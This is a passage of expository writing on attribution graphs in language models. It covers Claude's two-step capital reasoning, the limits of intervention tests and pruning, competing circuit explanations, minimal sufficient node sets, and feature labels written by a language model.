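In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to favour the answer, partly through a group labelled "say Austin", whose features make that word more likely. There are also direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route. The evidence for this account is of several kinds:

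| Part of the account | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which features are active, and how strongly | Calculated by the transcoder |
| How much one feature influences another | Calculated in the corrected replacement model |
| That a feature stands for Texas | The analyst's reading of example texts |
| Which features form a group | The analyst's judgement |
| How the answer changes when a group changes | Measured in Claude itself |
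| That Claude reasons in two steps | The analyst's conclusion from all of these |

The analysts interpreted some features quite loosely. One feature in the Texas group is active for text about law and government in Texas, but they disregarded the legal part because it seemed irrelevant to this prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues settled the feature labels and groups before testing them, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led Claude to give answers that weren't capitals.

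The researchers then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

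The tests are less strict than they may seem, because the researchers often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Setting it to 0 has too little effect. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the score for "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and the next-best answer has a score of 1. Setting the Texas features to 0 leaves "Austin" at 2, so Claude still answers "Austin". Reversing their sign lowers "Austin" to −1, so Claude gives the other answer. The second result would show that the Texas features can affect the answer, but not that they are necessary for getting it right.

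Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, without setting any feature to a negative value. They used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Setting the features for the intermediate step to 0 lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it. This supports the two-step account for questions of this kind, though in a different model.

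The way an intervention works also guarantees some of its results. Lindsey and colleagues apply a change over a range of layers and hold the outputs of the units there at precalculated values. Within that range, one feature's direct effect on another must match the graph, so a fall in the Texas features after suppressing the Dallas features may not confirm that the graph is right. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers.

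Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs on 20 prompts by removing every feature in turn. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they disturbed the original and the replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but increasingly differently after that. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

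### An addition problem

In the graph for "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel routes. One finds the last digit of the sum and the others estimate its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Claude answered 91. The graph helped predict which digit would change, but not its new value.

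Addition is unusual because the researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. These checks exposed many mistakes in labels based only on example texts. For instance, the researchers had labeled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Both labels fit the same example, but a reader who relied on the wrong one would expect the feature to respond to other sums, such as 7 + 8. Nobody can list every input relevant to a feature related to refusing requests, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

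### What a reader has to take in

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Stronger pruning makes it smaller but leaves more unexplained. The table shows four versions of the graph for one acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from other nodes in the graph, with influential nodes counting for more. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes doesn't count toward this share.

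| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The unexplained part grows with the number of steps. If 20% of the input is unexplained at each step, 64% remains traceable after two steps and 51% after three. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, completeness is 0.80 before pruning, but only 61% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts from error nodes.

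Readers usually see a simplified diagram with a few labelled groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these groups are enough to produce the answer, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. We therefore don't know how faithful the diagrams are.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can find the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Intervention tests can take longer. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, so at one hour per graph, a 500-token answer would take about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

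They also estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They say the figure is hard to pin down, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they considered satisfying.

One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" again. An attention head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", but the method leaves out this step. Similarly, when Claude correctly chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945, but didn't explain how Claude identified 1945 as the right date.

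In another case, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had made Claude refuse. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names turn off. To explain why Claude invents an answer, an analyst may need to know why those features were off, but they won't appear in the graph unless someone adds them.

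### From one prompt to many

A graph for one prompt doesn't show whether the same connections matter for other prompts. The weights between features could in principle show this, because the part of each weight that doesn't go through attention heads is the same for every prompt. But millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together and therefore never influence each other.

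Ameisen and colleagues filter these out with co-activation:

adjusted weight = weight × average of (activation of S × activation of T) ÷ average activation of T

If the weight from S to T is 5 but the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If the weight is only 1 but S has an activation of 2 whenever T is active, the adjusted weight is 2. In one example, the largest adjusted weights made much more sense than the largest original ones.

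But when one feature always turns another off, the two are never active together, so the formula also gives 0 for their connection, however important it is. The adjustment can also raise tiny weights to the top of the list just because the features they connect are often active together.

### Several graphs for the same answer

Méloux and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025, that different circuits can fit the same behaviour. If so, finding one that fits doesn't show that the network uses it.

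Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders and with transcoders whose features write to only one layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model answers "Denmark". The single-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaces with features in the first layer. The single-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is simpler but misrepresents the mechanism.

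Two accounts of a computation can agree on every input. For example, suppose features F and G both copy an input x, and the output is F + G. In one account, G gets its value from F, while in the other, both features read x directly.

| With x = 1 | G copies F | G reads x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2 | 2 |
| Remove G | 1 | 1 |
| Remove F | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts give the same activations and outputs for any x, and the same result when G is removed. They give different results only when F is removed. But if the experimenter removes F while holding G at its original value, as the usual intervention on a range of layers can do, the output is 1 in both cases.

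One answer to the objection is therefore that better experiments can rule out some of the candidate accounts, but only if the accounts make different predictions and someone runs the right test. The objection is strongest against circuits that researchers have tested only for whether they can produce the answer.

Two circuits can also both be correct but incomplete explanations of the same decision. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. When Claude completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one route starts from his name and favours basketball, while another starts from the word "sport" and favours sports in general.

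How much the differences matter also depends on the question. Both Copenhagen graphs lead from a city to its country, which is enough to show what information the answer depends on. But they would lead to different predictions about a change in a middle layer, so they aren't interchangeable as explanations of how the model processes that information.

### Fewer connections and smaller sets

The missing explanation of attention is easier to give for the models that Draye and colleagues retrained to use few attention links. For each pair of tokens, a head calculates the probability of opening a gate, and information passes only through open gates. Training penalises the expected number of open gates, but the penalty weakens automatically if the model's predictions become worse than a set limit.

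After retraining, circuits for particular tasks needed as little as a quarter of the heads. Attribution graphs also became easier to interpret, because an analyst can identify the few heads responsible for an arrow, whereas dozens can contribute to one in an ordinary model. Knowing which head copied "Sally" is only a step towards explaining why the head attended to that word. As with other kinds of retraining, the graph describes the altered model, not the original.

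Researchers can also trace circuits through a model's own units. This needs no transcoder, so there is no imitation error if the graph includes all the units. Arora and others give their main claim in the title of a 2026 paper, *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*, which Patel and colleagues cite. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than units on their measures of readability and completeness, even when they kept only the units' stronger activations. They still expect graphs of units to be useful. A circuit with few units could have size comprehensibility, but if those units are polysemantic, the reader still has to work out which of their meanings applies.

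Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for the smallest set of nodes that is enough to keep an answer the same when the prompt changes. They start with the nodes of an attribution graph, which they call neurons, and search in three steps:

1. Make altered versions of the prompt and record each node's highest activation. Multiply this by 6.5 to get the value at which to hold the node.
2. Starting with the nodes that contribute most to the answer, add a node to the set if holding it at its value preserves the answer in more of the altered prompts. Stop when the set preserves it in at least 90%.
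3. Remove any node that the set doesn't need to stay above 90%.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B with sentences from film reviews, the sets contained 1.5 nodes on average and preserved the answer 92% of the time. Holding the three nodes with the largest contributions preserved it only 46% of the time, and holding the top ten only 31%, although Yu and colleagues had also tuned the values for these. Large contributions are therefore a poor guide to which nodes are sufficient to preserve the answer. The search continues until a set reaches 90%, which makes the 92% less surprising.

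Such a set is useful for controlling a model but explains its decision poorly. Holding a node at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation puts the model in a state it probably never reaches on its own. In the Dallas example, forcing a "say Austin" feature to a very high value would probably make the model produce "Austin" after almost any prompt. The set's only member would have a perfectly clear name, but the set would include nothing about Texas.

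### Labels written by a language model

Many of the hours spent on a graph go into labelling and grouping its features. Patel and colleagues gave this work to OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. Labelling and grouping costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585.

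For 97 of the 100 questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate state or country. For two of the other three, suitable features were present but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them.

Patel and colleagues also compared these groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs that came with *circuit-tracer*, a public program by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) for computing attribution graphs, viewing them and changing the features. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to choose which of ten features belonged to it. In the other, it had to choose which five of ten texts activated a feature in the group.

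| Groups | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

A language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups, including those made by people, so these percentages don't measure agreement with the names that people had chosen. GPT-5 mini also has an advantage in the first test, because it forms groups by comparing written descriptions of features, and the test rewards this. People may group features because they play the same role in the graph. When the judge had to choose texts instead, the groups made by people did as well as those from the top 50 features.

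GPT-5 mini labels features without information about which ones influence each other, or where in the prompt and in which layer each is active. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. Such coarse labels are a serious weakness for explaining a decision, since two features with similar descriptions can have different functions.

The low cost does make it possible to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another language model pick the ten most promising, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and Gemma named a river when it continued the text. Patel and colleagues see this as a sign of planning, but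 it could also be a simple association, because "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. Suppressing the river features would show whether they make "Fork" more likely, but further tests would be needed to show that Gemma had planned the rest of the name.

A machine-written summary adds to a person's understanding if it lets them make correct predictions that they couldn't have made otherwise. If they can only read it and find it convincing, they have replaced trust in the model being studied with trust in the model that wrote the summary. Human analysts also mislabel features, as the addition example shows. But an analyst who has spent two hours on a graph has at least seen the example texts, while someone who receives a finished summary would have to go back to those texts to notice a mistake.

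A reader can test the summary's predictions instead of relying on it. If the label "Texas" is right, replacing that group with the group for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", regardless of who or what wrote the label. Patel and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses.

Such tests show whether a label is useful, but not whether a reader has understood the graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave it to readers to judge whether their groups make sense. Lindsey and colleagues believe that the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they didn't register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison. A stronger test would be to ask people who had not worked on a graph to predict the effects of changing its features, and compare them with people who had seen only the prompt and the answer.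 The Dallas example would be too easy, because anyone who knows American geography could guess "Sacramento" without a graph. It would be much harder to guess from general knowledge that, in the addition example, suppressing one digit gave 98 and suppressing the other gave 91.
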